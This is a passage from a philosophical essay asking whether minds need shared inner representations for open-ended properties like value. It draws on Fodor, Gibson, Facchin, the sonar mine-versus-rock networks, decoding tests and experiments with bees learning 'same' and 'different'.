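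The theory has trouble with open-ended properties, a problem the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes for the senses. Dogs cause the *dog* state through many different sights and sounds. If we break the link from one sight, the other sights and the sounds still cause the state, so there is no single link that all the others depend on. The relay machine has the same structure. If we disconnect either the coin detector or the banknote detector, the other can still close the relay. Since no link is fundamental, the relay has no content according to the theory.

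The clerk may be different. She treats coins as valuable because they are good for payment, and when she hears that the mint has withdrawn a coin, she stops treating it as valuable, although it looks the same. If she lost the ability to recognise coins, she would still recognise cheques. So her response to coins depends on a more general response to value, but not the other way round. Fodor needed this one-way dependence, which the case-by-case and relay machines both lack.

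Two objections limit this success. The first is that the clerk's responses depend on one another in this way because of what she believes about mints and payment, and beliefs already have content. According to the encyclopedia, several critics argue more generally that Fodor's dependencies seem to result from meaning, when they are supposed to create it. The second objection is that Fodor's theory requires a law connecting Xs with the state that means X, but his earlier argument about paramecia assumed that no law connects crumpled shirts with any inner state. If that assumption was right, the theory gives no content to a state that is supposed to mean *crumpled shirt*, which was his favourite example of something we must represent.

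According to the encyclopedia, philosophers have not agreed on how to separate the causes that fix content from those that do not, and their proposals repeatedly risk relying tacitly on meaning. That counts against claiming that anyone has *proved* (R). But the difficulty applies to *dog* as much as to *valuable*, so it gives no special reason to deny that people represent open-ended properties.

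### Does the content explain anything?

Some recent critics ask instead whether describing the clerk's state as a representation adds anything to an account of the mechanism. The representation-hungry challenge is also called the "scaling-up problem", because it concerns whether explanations that suit simple behaviour can be extended to thought. Matej Kohár's *The Scaling-Up Problem from a Mechanistic Point of View* (2025) addresses it under that name. Facchin lists Kohár's paper among the attempts to meet the challenge, in this case by appeal to mechanisms that do not represent. He adds that it is debatable whether a mechanistic explanation could be representational at all.

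Someone might doubt it because an explanation of this type describes a system's parts, what they do and how they are organised, and the merchant's solvency is not a part of the clerk. If he had secretly gone bankrupt an hour ago, her judgment would have been wrong, but the same state would have arisen in her and the same mechanism would have put his promise in the safe.

Facchin also follows Ramsey in placing the burden of proof on representationalists. Both sides agree that the clerk's behaviour depends on her inner states. Representationalists also claim that these states have content, so they must show what this claim contributes.

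Their best answer is probably about failure and learning. Suppose the clerk's losses from forgeries fall by half over a year. Describing her muscles on each occasion does not explain why. The explanation is that she was taking forged notes for genuine ones, the bank's refusals exposed this, and she changed her checks until her judgments matched the facts more closely. That explanation makes sense only if there is something her judgments were supposed to match. A critic could accurately restate all this as a rising correlation between her inner state and what banks accept. But this would not explain why that correlation rises, when her state also correlates with the weight of paper in the tray and many other things. If the critic adds that her learning corrects departures from this correlation but not from the others, the two descriptions become so similar that the remaining disagreement may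 be largely about the word "representation".

Mechanistic and representational explanations may also be compatible. Lee and Calder consider the possibility that cognitive science has several legitimate frameworks, only some of which refer to representations. One can accept this without treating representations as a convenient fiction, because they could be real and still be irrelevant to certain explanations, just as a banknote's value is real but irrelevant to how it burns.

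Degenaar and Myin end by suggesting, without developing the idea, that sophisticated thinking, of the kind that perhaps only language users can do, might involve only public symbols. A person would learn to use words and signs with other people, and might later exercise that skill with no symbol in front of her or in her head. We would then look for what stands for value in public symbols rather than inside the clerk. For her work, what the coin, the cheque and the promise have in common would be the word "valuable" in the office ledger and her training in how to use it.

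## Can the environment supply the unity instead?

If the word "valuable" in the office ledger can reduce what the clerk must do in her head, other things outside it may reduce this further. In the imagined world where every mint, bank and merchant uses the same dye, a sorter needs only one detector, because the people who apply the dye have given the realisers something in common. Several critics of representation think real surroundings are often like this. If the surroundings contain one usable signal for a property, a perceiver needs only a sense organ that responds to it, and the variety of the realisers is no reason to look for anything more inside.

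### Gibson's invariants

James Gibson thought that psychologists had underestimated how much information light carries. The light that reaches the eye varies endlessly at individual points, but its larger patterns can stay the same. When one object passes behind another, the visible texture of the farther one disappears along the edge of the nearer one, whether a bus is passing behind a wall or a cat behind a curtain. Gibson called such constant patterns *invariants*. In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), he argued that perceivers pick them up directly, without memory, inference or mental representations.

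He extended the idea to *affordances*, which are roughly what an animal can do with things, such as eat them or use them as weapons. A rock, a chair leg and a frozen fish can all serve as weapons, so affordances are often disjunctive and open-ended. Being good for payment looks like an affordance too, at least for people who trade. If the light from valuable things contained an invariant, the clerk would only need to be sensitive to it.

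Fodor and Pylyshyn (1981), in *How direct is visual perception?*, replied that this theory is empty unless something limits what counts as an invariant. All shoes have the property of being a shoe, so one could "explain" how people recognise shoes by saying that they pick up that property. The art critic Bernard Berenson could tell by looking whether a painting was a genuine Leonardo. Saying that he picked up the property of having been painted by Leonardo would not explain how he did it. Likewise, saying that the clerk picks up the cheque's value would not explain how the clerk does so.

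So Gibson needed a test for what perceivers can pick up, and the test could not simply be whether they can perceive it. One test Fodor and Pylyshyn considered was whether the property is projectible, meaning that it figures in laws.

Laws connect the texture of a surface with the light that it reflects, so texture passes this test. Having been painted by Leonardo fails it, as it should. But affordances usually fail as well, since there are presumably no laws about how edible things or writing implements structure light. Things with the same affordance often have a similar shape, and laws do connect shape with light. But then the perceiver has detected only the shape, and must still get from the shape to the affordance. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that this step had to be an inference, which Gibson had ruled out. (Fodor's later argument about nonnomic properties relies on the same distinction.)

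They also asked how direct perception could go wrong. Someone who eats a poisonous mushroom can't have picked up its edibility, because it wasn't edible. She may have picked up its *apparent* edibility, but the mushroom really had that property, so her mistake must lie in what she concluded from it. Fodor and Pylyshyn report a proposal by two of Gibson's followers, Michael Turvey and Robert Shaw, that perception can be neither right nor wrong. More recently, Favela and Chemero have argued that the problem of illusion dissolves once we consider how a creature engages with its affordances. That seems promising for a straight stick that looks bent in water, because a person who reaches for it soon corrects her grip, but less promising for a forged note that feels genuine however long the clerk handles it.

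### Laws for an animal and its surroundings

Gibson's defenders answered that there are laws about affordances, provided that the laws describe an animal and its surroundings together. Certain South African limpets flee from a predator or attack it, depending on their size relative to the predator. Neither physics nor zoology has a category of things that a limpet of a given size can attack, but the limpets' behaviour is still regular. The defenders also restricted the word "perception" to relations that such laws cover. They took the central cases to be those in which perception guides movement, as when someone keeps her balance while writing. They did not expect the same theory to explain how a viewer recognises a masked man as the Lone Ranger.

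They then turned the complaint against their critics. If an animal *infers* that something is a barrier from the light it reflects, it must already have a hypothesis about barriers to test. It cannot have got all such hypotheses by inference, because each inference would have needed an earlier hypothesis. It is fair to ask where the first hypothesis came from, and the clerk's apprentice faced a version of this problem when she met a form of payment unlike anything in her training.

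The limpets are a good answer to the claim that affordances cannot be lawful. But the predator's relative size must make some difference to what reaches the limpet's senses. With money, there may be no such difference. A genuine note and an excellent forgery reflect the same light, and a cheque looks the same after the bank closes the account. So no law can connect the light from these objects with their value, even a law specific to clerks.

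An ecological psychologist will say that perceivers don't have to stop at one look. They move, handle things and go on sampling, and the clerk can telephone the bank. The call gives her the information she needs about the cheque. But she checks a coin differently, perhaps by weighing it, and the reading on the scales is nothing like what she hears on the telephone. By exploring further, she can therefore learn about every item on the tray without ever receiving a signal common to them all.

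Gibson's defenders accepted that inference has a place in mental life outside perception as they defined it, and the clerk's judgments of value may belong there. Later ecological psychologists have tried to extend their approach to more of this territory. Bruineberg, Chemero and Rietveld (2019) introduced what they call general ecological information to explain "higher" cognition, but Facchin lists their work among the attempts that have failed to convince representationalists. Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018) had tried to solve the same problem.

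### A traveller in Milan

Facchin tries to avoid this stand-off by using only premises that a representationalist would not dispute. He challenges an assumption that he finds in Clark and Toribio's argument and calls the *informational unavailability presupposition*. On this assumption, when a target is absent or abstract, and so does not itself give an agent the information it needs, the rest of the environment generally does not provide that information either. Without this assumption, the agent's success is no reason to think that the information comes from an inner representation.

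Clark and Toribio make this assumption in one of their examples. Macaques avoid fights with animals they have seen grooming a high-ranking female, because she is likely to support those animals. They do so long after the grooming has ended, so Clark and Toribio thought that a good explanation would, at least at first sight, mention stored representations of past grooming and rank. Facchin replies that closely affiliated monkeys tend to stay near each other, and that signs of dominance can be so plain that even untrained human observers notice them. A macaque might therefore be able to tell whom to avoid by looking at who is sitting with whom. He adds that comparative psychologists, following Morgan's canon, do not credit an animal with representations until they have ruled out simpler explanations based on association.

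Facchin's main example is a traveller, Benedetta, who lands at Malpensa airport on her first visit to Milan and wants to see the cathedral. The cathedral is about 60 kilometres away, so no signal from it reaches her, and she has no mental map of the city. But she gets there easily because she has signs to the station, maps in the metro, people to ask and a telephone. He regards the trains she needs as abstract targets because no special signal marks them as the right ones.

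Facchin argues that such cases are normal. Bartenders line up glasses in the order of the drinks they have to make, so they don't have to remember it. Designers think with sketches and models. Robots with no memory have learned to find their way through T-shaped mazes by using their position relative to the walls as a record of what they had encountered. Animals can also make information easier to use by how they move. Jumping spiders do this when they scan a route to their prey, and bees may do it when they inspect items in sequence.

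Facchin acknowledges that none of this shows that Benedetta has no representations in her head. He argues only that her success does not by itself give us a reason to posit them. This conclusion would still be enough to undermine the challenge if it held for abstract targets as well as absent ones.

### Who reads the signs?

Facchin considers the objection that his example deals only with absence. Someone who cannot interpret an exit sign cannot tell from its shape where the exit is. Benedetta must also select the useful signs from many others, following those to the metro instead of those to the toilets. Perhaps she needs inner representations both to interpret the signs and to select among them.

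He answers that the purpose of public signs is to make information available, so anyone who denies that they do this must offer another theory of signs. *How* Benedetta uses them is a good question, but answering it would require a non-representational account of her mind, which he has not promised. He also thinks representations would not solve the problem of selection. If she needed a representation to decide which sign to trust, she would need something else to decide which representation to trust, and so on without end.

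Facchin's example of selection without representation is a robot that Barbara Webb built to imitate female crickets, which find males by their song. As he describes it, the cricket's body picks out the song by letting through only the right sounds. This is a convincing account of selection, but the males the cricket looks for all produce the right kind of song. Things that share an abstract property such as value have no common signal that a body could let through. Facchin's other example, Ramsey's spark plugs, does involve unlike inputs, but only a few, all wired in by an engineer.

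Facchin's answer is sufficient for absent things. Clark and Toribio reasoned that the information had to come from inside the agent because it could not come from outside. This reasoning fails if a sign supplies the information, regardless of how the traveller reads the sign.

The reasoning for abstract properties was different. The difficulty there was that information about coins, cheques and promises reaches the clerk in different forms, not that she lacked information about the cheque. Signs can add to the number of forms. An arrow, a wall map, her telephone or a stranger's directions could each lead Benedetta to board the right train. The example leaves open whether they would first put her into some common state, which is what (C) is about. So Facchin can reject the presupposition without answering the argument for convergence.

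The environment would supply the unity if all the realisers carried the same mark. Suppose the Vatican fixes the same tag to everything the Pope owns. The auditor then only has to look for tags, and the difference between a ring and a bicycle no longer matters. But somebody has to decide what to tag. If that person does it by recognising the Pope's belongings, we can ask the same questions about that person as we asked about the auditor. The auditor will also make mistakes when a new gift arrives without a tag, or when a thief moves a tag to something else.

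One of Facchin's examples avoids this difficulty, though he uses it to make a point about memory. Several species of wasp chemically mark places they have searched. Those places may have nothing else in common, and there is no fixed list of them. But a wasp does not have to recognise a searched place to mark it, because she is searching it at the time. A cook does the same by moving each mushroom to a second pile after washing it. Here the environment does supply the unity. All the marked places still produce a common inner state in the wasp, since each stimulates her sense of smell, but this makes (C) true only in the trivial way that it is true of a dye detector.

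The method works because the same animal brings about the property and later needs the mark. Mints and banks do something similar when they stamp and print what they issue. But the many issuers use different marks, forgers copy the marks, and a cheque keeps its printing after the account is empty.

### Mines and rocks

Facchin also offers an example without labels. In 1988 Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski trained small artificial neural networks to tell whether a sonar echo came from a mine or a rock. Facchin says that a network with no hidden layer, meaning no units between its inputs and outputs, did this with high accuracy. Philosophers who find representations in such networks usually look for them in the hidden layer. He concludes that the echo alone must have contained enough information to tell mines from rocks, although no obvious signature distinguishes them.

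According to the notes that accompany the data, *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, the researchers recorded 111 echoes from a metal cylinder, which served as the "mine", and 97 from roughly cylindrical rocks. They represented each echo as 60 numbers, one for the energy in each frequency band. In one series of experiments, they divided the 208 echoes at random into 13 groups, trained on 12 and tested on the other. In another, they split the echoes into two halves and tried to balance the angles from which the sonar had struck the objects across them.

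| Hidden units | Unseen echoes correct, random division | Unseen echoes correct, balanced division |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 81.9% | 85.7% |
| 12 | 84.7% | 90.4% |
| 24 | 84.5% | 89.2% |

The network without hidden units had learned something, since it beat the 53 per cent it would have scored by answering "mine" for every echo. But on the balanced division it made nearly three times as many mistakes as the network with twelve hidden units. The difference was smaller on the random divisions, where scores also varied more from one test to another.

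Poor training may explain part of the gap, since the network without hidden units classified only 79.3 per cent of its *training* echoes correctly on the balanced division. Torres-Moreno and Gordon (2009), in *An optimal linear separator for the Sonar Signals Classification task*, showed that it could have done better by finding a single weighted sum that classifies all 208 echoes correctly. Cover's formula counts the ways a weighted sum can split a set of points, given how many numbers can be adjusted. Here there are 61, a weight for each of the 60 measurements and a threshold. If the echoes had been labelled by coin toss, the chance that some weighted sum could split 104 of them correctly would have been about 96 per cent, but for all 208 it would have been less than one in a billion. So the weighted sum reflects a real difference between the two sets of echoes, which supports Facchin.

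But those weights came from training on every echo, leaving none for testing. When Torres-Moreno and Gordon trained on one half and tested on the other, their network without hidden units got 19.2 per cent of the unseen echoes wrong, and 23.1 per cent when they swapped the halves. Gorman and Sejnowski's network with twelve hidden units got 9.6 per cent wrong on its balanced test. The training methods differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the hidden units helped with new cases.

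The task is also a poor model of an open-ended disjunctive property. The network learned to distinguish a metal cylinder from rock, using echoes recorded from angles spanning 90 degrees for the cylinder and 180 for the rock. There are endless possible echoes, as there are endless acorns, but echoes from the same object tend to be alike. A program that gave each new echo the label of the most similar stored one was right 82.7 per cent of the time. That method would fail on the clerk's tray, where the thing most like a genuine note is a forgery. Being a mine in the ordinary sense might be open-ended, since people could build mines in new shapes and materials, but nobody tested the network on those.

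Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams explained in *Learning Internal Representations* (1986) that networks without hidden units give similar outputs to similar inputs, so they cannot learn a task in which the inputs that belong together are very unlike one another. If such a network does learn a task, that is evidence that the inputs were more alike than they seemed. Facchin could welcome this, and say that many properties seem abstract only because we have overlooked a usable pattern in the signal. That may well be true of sonar echoes, but it gives us little reason to expect a pattern shared by coins, cheques and promises.

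A few of the random divisions gave poor results, presumably because the test group included angles that were rare in the training groups. The networks seem to have had trouble with unfamiliar views of familiar objects. This is another reason for caution, because a new form of payment differs from the old ones by much more than a change of viewing angle.

### Has someone already met the challenge?

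For readers who still accept the presupposition, Facchin falls back on his argument that simple robots already meet the challenge, given how representationalists describe vision and movement. He thinks representationalists cannot avoid this conclusion by changing their account, because they would then have to accept a direct theory like Gibson's.

One could accept Gibson's theory for some properties and reject it for others. For example, one can agree that the light reaching a moving observer specifies the size and slant of surfaces, but deny that it specifies which things belong to the Pope. Fodor and Pylyshyn's test distinguishes these cases because laws connect the slant of a surface with the light, but no law connects the light with belonging to the Pope.

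The two kinds of case also pose opposite problems. In Facchin's example of the two spheres, one signal has many possible sources. The Pope's ring and his bicycle share a property but produce different images, so many signals correspond to one property. A robot that copes with the first problem, perhaps by moving until the two spheres look different, has done nothing to address the second.

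## How is a shared state detected, and what has been found in animals?

We can check the convergence claim (C) in the sorting machines by following the wires. Researchers usually can't do that with animals, so they rely on behaviour, recordings of neurons, and the effects of interfering with the brain. A system without a shared inner state can pass some of their four main tests, so it matters which ones an animal has passed.

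Suppose a crow has learned that a keeper will swap food for bottle caps and bits of ribbon, but not for corks or leaves. A cap and a ribbon look and feel different. The crow may have one inner state for everything it can trade, or a separate link between each kind of object and picking it up.

### Offering something new

The simplest test is behavioural transfer. The crow watches the keeper give another crow food for a key, and then a researcher offers the observing crow a key and a nail. If it takes the key, it has transferred its trading to a new realiser. The researcher must not reward the crow during the test, because the reward could teach it to choose keys. One right choice may be luck, but a crow that guessed would choose correctly in fifteen or more of twenty trials only about 2 per cent of the time.

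Transfer shows that the crow has not simply memorised a set of objects, but it could still be responding to resemblance, since a key is metal, like a bottle cap. Experiments on bees raise the same difficulty. *Learning of Abstract Concepts and Rules by the Honeybee* (Zhang, 2006) describes bees that saw a picture at the entrance to a maze and then had to choose the picture of the same type from four others. The types were star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes. The bees did better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing, even when all four choices were new to them, but star-shaped flowers look rather alike. *Insect Bio-inspired Neural Network Provides New Evidence...* (Roper, Fernando and Chittka, 2017) compared simple models of the bee brain with real bees, using patterns without colour, and gives evidence that simple feature detectors can support generalisation.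 If a few such detectors are enough, success with new flowers is weak evidence about responses to properties whose realisers look nothing like one another.

A failed test is also hard to interpret. *Prior associations affect bumblebees' generalization performance* discusses bumblebees that failed a transfer test with coloured balls, and notes that they may have lacked the concept, been confused by the new situation, or persisted with what they had learned before.

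In a more revealing version of the test, the experimenter teaches the crow a new response to one kind of object, as when the clerk's employer taught her to photograph cheques, and then checks whether the crow responds the same way to the other kinds. If the crow learns to drop caps into a box and immediately does the same with ribbons, something inside the crow probably connects caps with ribbons.

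### Reading the neurons

In a *decoding* test, researchers record from many neurons while the crow looks at caps, ribbons, corks and leaves. They then fit a decoder, usually a weighted sum of the neurons' firing rates, to predict whether the crow can trade the object. If the decoder beats chance on recordings that were not used to fit it, the neurons carry information about whether the object is tradable.

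This is much weaker than (C). Each kind of object might have its own unrelated pattern of activity, and a researcher could still fit a reader that outputs "tradable" for both caps and ribbons. The connection between caps and ribbons would then be in the reader and not in the crow. The layer of forty random units described earlier is an extreme case, since a researcher could fit a reader to it for almost any grouping of forty objects.

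Successful decoding also doesn't prove that the crow *uses* the information. Suppose the three detectors in the case-by-case sorting machine hum at different pitches when they accept an item. An engineer could learn to tell from the sound when the machine has found something valuable. But the machine doesn't use the sound, and it would sort just as well if it were silent. Neurons may similarly carry information that no later neuron uses.

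Researchers can get better evidence that the crow uses the shared state by looking at its mistakes. If the crow mistakenly offers the keeper a leaf, and the reader's output is also "tradable", the recorded activity matches the crow's behavior more closely than it matches the object. This is still only a correlation, because something earlier in the brain could cause both the activity and the mistake.

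### Fitting on some realisers and testing on others

*Cross-condition generalisation* is a stricter test on the same recordings. The researchers fit the reader on caps and corks only, then try it on ribbons and leaves. The table gives invented firing rates, in spikes per second, for two neurons in two possible crows.

| Object | Crow with separate states: neurons 1 and 2 | Crow with a shared state: neurons 1 and 2 |
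|---|---|---|
| Cap (tradable) | 8, 2 | 8, 2 |
| Cork (worthless) | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Ribbon (tradable) | 2, 8 | 8, 8 |
| Leaf (worthless) | 2, 2 | 2, 8 |

Ordinary decoding works perfectly in both crows. In the crow with separate states, a decoder can add the two neurons' firing rates and classify any sum above seven as tradable. In the other crow, it can use neuron 1 alone.

A reader trained only on caps and corks will use neuron 1 in both crows, because neuron 2 does not distinguish those objects. It might classify an object as tradable whenever neuron 1 fires more than five times a second. In the crow with separate states, neuron 1 fires twice a second for both ribbons and leaves, so the reader classifies both as worthless and is right half the time, which is chance. In the crow with a shared state, the reader classifies ribbons and leaves correctly without having been trained on either.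 The shared state need not be in a single neuron, since the same test works on a pattern across thousands of them.

The test may detect the crow's preparation to respond, whereas (C) requires a state distinct from the response. If the crow picks up everything it can trade, neurons that prepare it to reach will fire for caps and ribbons alike, and a reader fitted to them will generalise perfectly. The researchers should therefore vary what the crow has to do, perhaps by making it pick up tradable objects on some days and push them away on others. The prospect of food may also make the crow more alert, and alertness would generalise too, so they should include things that excite the crow but that it can't trade, such as a rival.

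### Changing the state

In an *intervention*, researchers change the suspected state and watch what else changes. Suppose the crow trades caps and ribbons, hides them from other crows and chases off thieves. If one inner state produces all three behaviors, silencing it should weaken them for both kinds of object. The crow should still be able to fly and to tell a cap from a ribbon. Switching the state on while the crow looks at a cork should make it trade, hide and guard the cork.

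The check on flying is important because an intervention can stop every response to valuable items without acting on a state for value, as cutting the power to a sorting machine would. Switching the state on is therefore more informative than switching it off, since it should produce a particular set of responses to something that does not normally get them. If the intervention affects trading but not hiding, the state is probably specific to trading.

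Of the four tests, only intervention directly shows that the animal uses the state, but it does not establish the representation claim (R). The relay would pass this test, because an engineer who holds it closed by hand starts the motor, the counter and the printer together.

### Bees that learned "same" and "different"

In 2001 Martin Giurfa, Shaowu Zhang and three colleagues reported that honeybees can learn to choose whatever matches something they have just seen. Sameness is an open-ended disjunctive property of pairs, because its realisers are unlike one another and nobody could list them all. Blue followed by blue is one realiser, and lemon scent followed by lemon scent is another.

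Giurfa (2021) explains the design in *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees*. Each bee flew into a Y-shaped maze, passing a sample at the entrance. Inside, it chose between two arms, one marked with the sample and the other with something different. The matching arm held sugar solution. The sample changed between two alternatives, and the sugar switched sides unpredictably, so the bee could not succeed by always choosing blue or always turning left.

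One group of bees trained for 60 trials on matching blue and yellow discs, and another trained on matching vertical and horizontal stripes. When the researchers swapped the materials, bees that had only matched colours chose the matching stripes, and bees that had only matched stripes chose the matching colour. Bees also transferred matching from odours to colours. Other bees learned to choose whatever differed from the sample, and transferred that rule as well. Zhang adds that laboratories in Canberra and Berlin ran the experiments at the same time and got the same results.

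Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues (2018), in *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network*, report that the bees averaged around 75 per cent correct with both the training materials and new ones, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They also note that the bees got no reward during the transfer tests, so they could not have learned the answers there. Kenneth Lee's news report on the experiments gives p < 0.0001 for learning to match colours and p < 0.0005 for transfer to the orientation of patterns.

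Bees behaving in very different ways could produce the same average of 75 per cent correct. Every bee might follow the rule on half of its visits and guess on the rest, or half of the bees might always follow it while the others only guess. Giurfa insists on tracking individual bees for this kind of reason. He criticises a later study of bumblebees that let a whole colony into the arena and pooled the choices, because individuals do the learning and nobody could tell how many of the choices each bee had made.

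Zhang describes an experiment on order in which bees had similar scores. The bees passed two patterns in a tunnel and had to match the first one. They were right 73 per cent of the time with the training patterns, and 66 and 65 per cent with two sets of new patterns. Unlike in the 2001 experiment, performance fell slightly when the materials changed.

Some critics think the bees were only showing "flower constancy", a forager's habit of returning to the same species of flower while it still provides food. Giurfa answers that constancy depends on reward, and the bees got no reward at the sample. Constancy also can't explain why bees learned to choose what *differed* from the sample. This seems to rule out flower constancy, but not every associative explanation. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* accepts that the bees transferred perfectly, even across the senses,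 but leaves open whether explaining this requires a concept of matching or whether associative processes are enough.

The transfer shows that the bees had not just memorised pairs such as "blue, then blue". Resemblance is also an unlikely explanation, since a pair of matching smells has no colour or shape. But someone who can compare two things for sameness can apply the same comparison to anything she can perceive, whereas judging value can require knowing who issued something or whether a merchant is solvent.

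Another experiment Zhang describes is closer to value in this respect. Bees flew through a maze in which horizontal stripes at the entrance meant they should choose blue at the next stage and then a disc with sectors. Vertical stripes meant green and then a pattern of rings. When the researchers changed the order so that the maze began with a colour or a disc, the bees still chose the items that belonged with it. Zhang concludes that the bees had sorted the six items into two sets, and that seeing any item made them recall the other two in its set.

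Blue, horizontal stripes and a sectored disc have nothing obvious in common, so these sets are as mixed as the things on the clerk's tray. But direct links between the items could explain the result without a shared inner state. Linking each of three items directly to the other two takes six links, and so does linking all three to and from a shared state. With ten items, direct links would number ninety and links through a shared state only twenty, so a larger set would be a better test. These sets were also closed, whereas the pairs that count as the same are endless. Neither experiment combines an open-ended list with realisers that no general comparison can unite.

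### A small circuit that can do the same

Cope and colleagues asked how an insect brain could learn sameness and difference. They note that matching two known colours is an exclusive-or problem. A network with a hidden layer can solve it, but what it learns about blue and yellow does not transfer to stripes. Their model therefore relies on an effect that occurs when a bee encounters any stimulus a second time.

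The model copies a part of the bee brain called the mushroom bodies. Signals from the senses go to neurons called Kenyon cells, of which the full model has 5,000. In real bees, the Kenyon cells' response drops by up to half when a stimulus is repeated soon afterwards, and the model includes a drop of 30 per cent. Six inhibitory neurons add up the activity of all the Kenyon cells and fire only if the total is high, so they fire for any new stimulus but not for a repeated one.

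The inhibitory neurons act on output cells for "go" and "no-go", and reward changes how strongly they inhibit "go". Suppose, to simplify, that a new stimulus excites both outputs by 1, a repeated one excites both by 0.7, and the inhibition of "no-go" is fixed at 0.5. If training has raised the inhibition of "go" to 0.8, a new stimulus leaves "go" at 0.2 and "no-go" at 0.5, so the bee tends to turn away. A repeated stimulus triggers no inhibition, so both outputs stay at 0.7 and the bee eventually goes in, which means it has learned to choose what matches. If training has instead lowered the inhibition of "go" to 0.2, a new stimulus leaves "go" at 0.8, above "no-go" at 0.5, and the bee chooses what is different.

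The researchers ran 360 versions of the model in most conditions, each with different random wiring, and treated each version as a separate bee. The simulated bees learned at about the same rate as real ones and transferred both rules to new stimuli. Like real bees, they were slower to learn to choose the different stimulus than the matching one. When the researchers prevented learning in the connections from the inhibitory neurons but left those neurons active, transfer disappeared. With learning only in the ordinary pathway, which runs directly from Kenyon cells to the outputs, the model transferred the rules no better than it did with no learning at all.

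Cope and colleagues conclude that abstract concept learning may not need a higher cognitive process. They may be right, but their model does contain a shared inner state. Its inhibitory neurons fire for a new colour, pattern or smell. Later processing uses this firing, which is distinct from the response because the same firing can lead a bee to enter an arm or avoid it, depending on its training. So (C) is true of the model for the property of being *different* from what came before. It is harder to say whether (C) is true for sameness, because the neurons are silent both when a stimulus matches and when there is no stimulus.

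The model can group unlike stimuli by a simple process because the bee's nervous system marks those it has already encountered. The Kenyon cells respond more weakly to these stimuli, and this weaker response works much like the chemical that a wasp leaves on places she has searched. No such process could mark everything valuable, since a thing's value does not depend on whether the clerk has seen it before.

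It is also unclear whether the firing represents novelty or strong stimulation. The inhibitory neurons respond to the total activity of the Kenyon cells, and Cope and colleagues describe this pathway as sensitive to the magnitude of a stimulus. If so, the circuit could respond to a repeated colour as if it were new when the colour is much brighter the second time, or to a new colour as if it were repeated when it is very faint. On some theories of representation, that would be a reason to say the neurons represent strong stimulation and not novelty, though the state would be shared in either case.

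It is less certain how far real bees work this way. Cope and colleagues set the threshold of the model's inhibitory neurons by hand so that only new stimuli would cross it. The weakened response of real Kenyon cells lasts several minutes, whereas Giurfa puts a bee's memory of the sample at about five seconds. Zhang, Bock and colleagues (2005) found in *Visual working memory in decision making by honey bees* that matching gets worse as the delay grows. The model does not reproduce this decline because it weakens the response to a repeated stimulus by a fixed amount. Cope and colleagues accept that the model supports only a rather limited form of concept learning, restricted to short delays.

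They also predict that bees will start with a bias towards new stimuli, and they see signs of one in the data from 2001. Giurfa writes that the learning curves for some of these tasks show no bias at the start. He nevertheless finds the model attractive because it shows that a kind of architecture the bee brain already has can produce the behaviour. He still credits bees with "an abstract representation of sameness". The two positions are compatible if "representation" is used in its modest sense, because the model's inhibitory neurons carry information about novelty and guide the bee's behaviour.

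### Counting with four neurons

Bees can also match by number. In the experiments that Giurfa reviews, bees saw two or three items at the entrance to a tunnel and then had to choose the display with the same number. *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee* reports that bees could match three blue dots to three yellow lemons in a random arrangement, and vice versa. They began to fail when the sample had four items.

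Vasas and Chittka (2018) offer a simpler explanation than a concept of three for how bees recognise the displays of three items, which have no one shape or colour in common. Bees fly along a display and inspect its items in turn. When Vasas and Chittka gave a circuit of four artificial neurons the visual input that a bee receives on such a flight, the circuit could reliably estimate the number of items. They suggest that the elegance of the bees' solution may lie in how the bees fly and not in any concept of "more", "less" or "zero".

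Scanning lets a bee respond to a series of events instead of a whole pattern, which is easier. Three items in a row and three in a triangle make different patterns on the eye, but a bee that passes them one by one meets three items either way. MaBouDi, Samadi Galpayage Dona and colleagues (2020) report in *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns* that bumblebees solve number tasks by scanning. *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task into a Simple Discrimination...* describes a similar shortcut for spatial relations, in which bees use stereotyped flight movements to inspect the parts of a pattern in turn.

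This supports the critics who think that behaviour can replace inner complexity, but the circuit still needs a shared state. Something in it has to track how many items have gone by and end up in much the same condition after any three. According to *Numerical Cognition Based on Precise Counting with a Single Spiking Neuron*, the four-neuron circuit detects whether a particular feature, such as yellow, has appeared more or less often than a preset number. Different arrangements of the same number of yellow items therefore lead to the same count. To match dots with lemons, a bee would also need a signal that both kinds of item produce, and flying past them doesn't by itself provide one.

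The same article notes that Vasas and Chittka tuned their circuit by hand, and raises the question of how a brain could learn such connections. The clerk's apprentice faced the same difficulty. A hand-tuned circuit shows how little machinery is enough to respond to a property, but not how an animal could acquire that machinery.

### What recordings add

Giurfa wrote in 2021 that the essential task for the future was to identify the circuits that bees use to learn concepts. The clearest candidate for a shared state in an insect comes from the fruit fly. Cope and colleagues describe neurons in its mushroom bodies that respond to many stimuli, but much less to those the fly has recently encountered. They call these cells clear novelty detectors and add that nobody had found such a neuron in bees.

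These cells should do well on cross-condition generalisation, since roughly the same firing rate ought to separate new from repeated presentations of one smell as of another. That result would be good evidence of convergence. To show that the fly uses the state, a researcher would also have to silence the cells and test whether the fly then treated familiar smells as new, or new ones as familiar, in several kinds of behaviour.

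The evidence from monkeys that Cope and colleagues cite is more mixed. Activity in the prefrontal cortex of rhesus monkeys correlates with success at recognising sameness, which encouraged the view that such learning depends on the mammalian neocortex. But prefrontal neurons are also quite specific to particular stimuli in matching tasks. A set of neurons that each respond to a different matching picture could allow excellent decoding without any shared state, as in the crow with separate states. Alternatively, the population as a whole could show a common pattern across matching pictures even though no single cell does. Fitting a decoder on some pictures and testing it on others would distinguish these possibilities, which the correlation cannot do.

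Capuchin monkeys also recognise sameness equally well after short and long delays, which the bee model could not do. Cope and colleagues expect larger brains to have further mechanisms for this, so the circuit sufficient for a bee may be a poor guide to how monkeys recognise sameness.

### The macaques and the burden of proof

The macaques that Clark and Toribio discuss avoid fights with monkeys they have seen grooming a high-ranking female. Facchin thinks that what the macaques can see may be enough to explain this. Monkeys that get on well forage together and sleep in the same safe places, so a macaque will often see the groomer and the female together and can come to associate the two.

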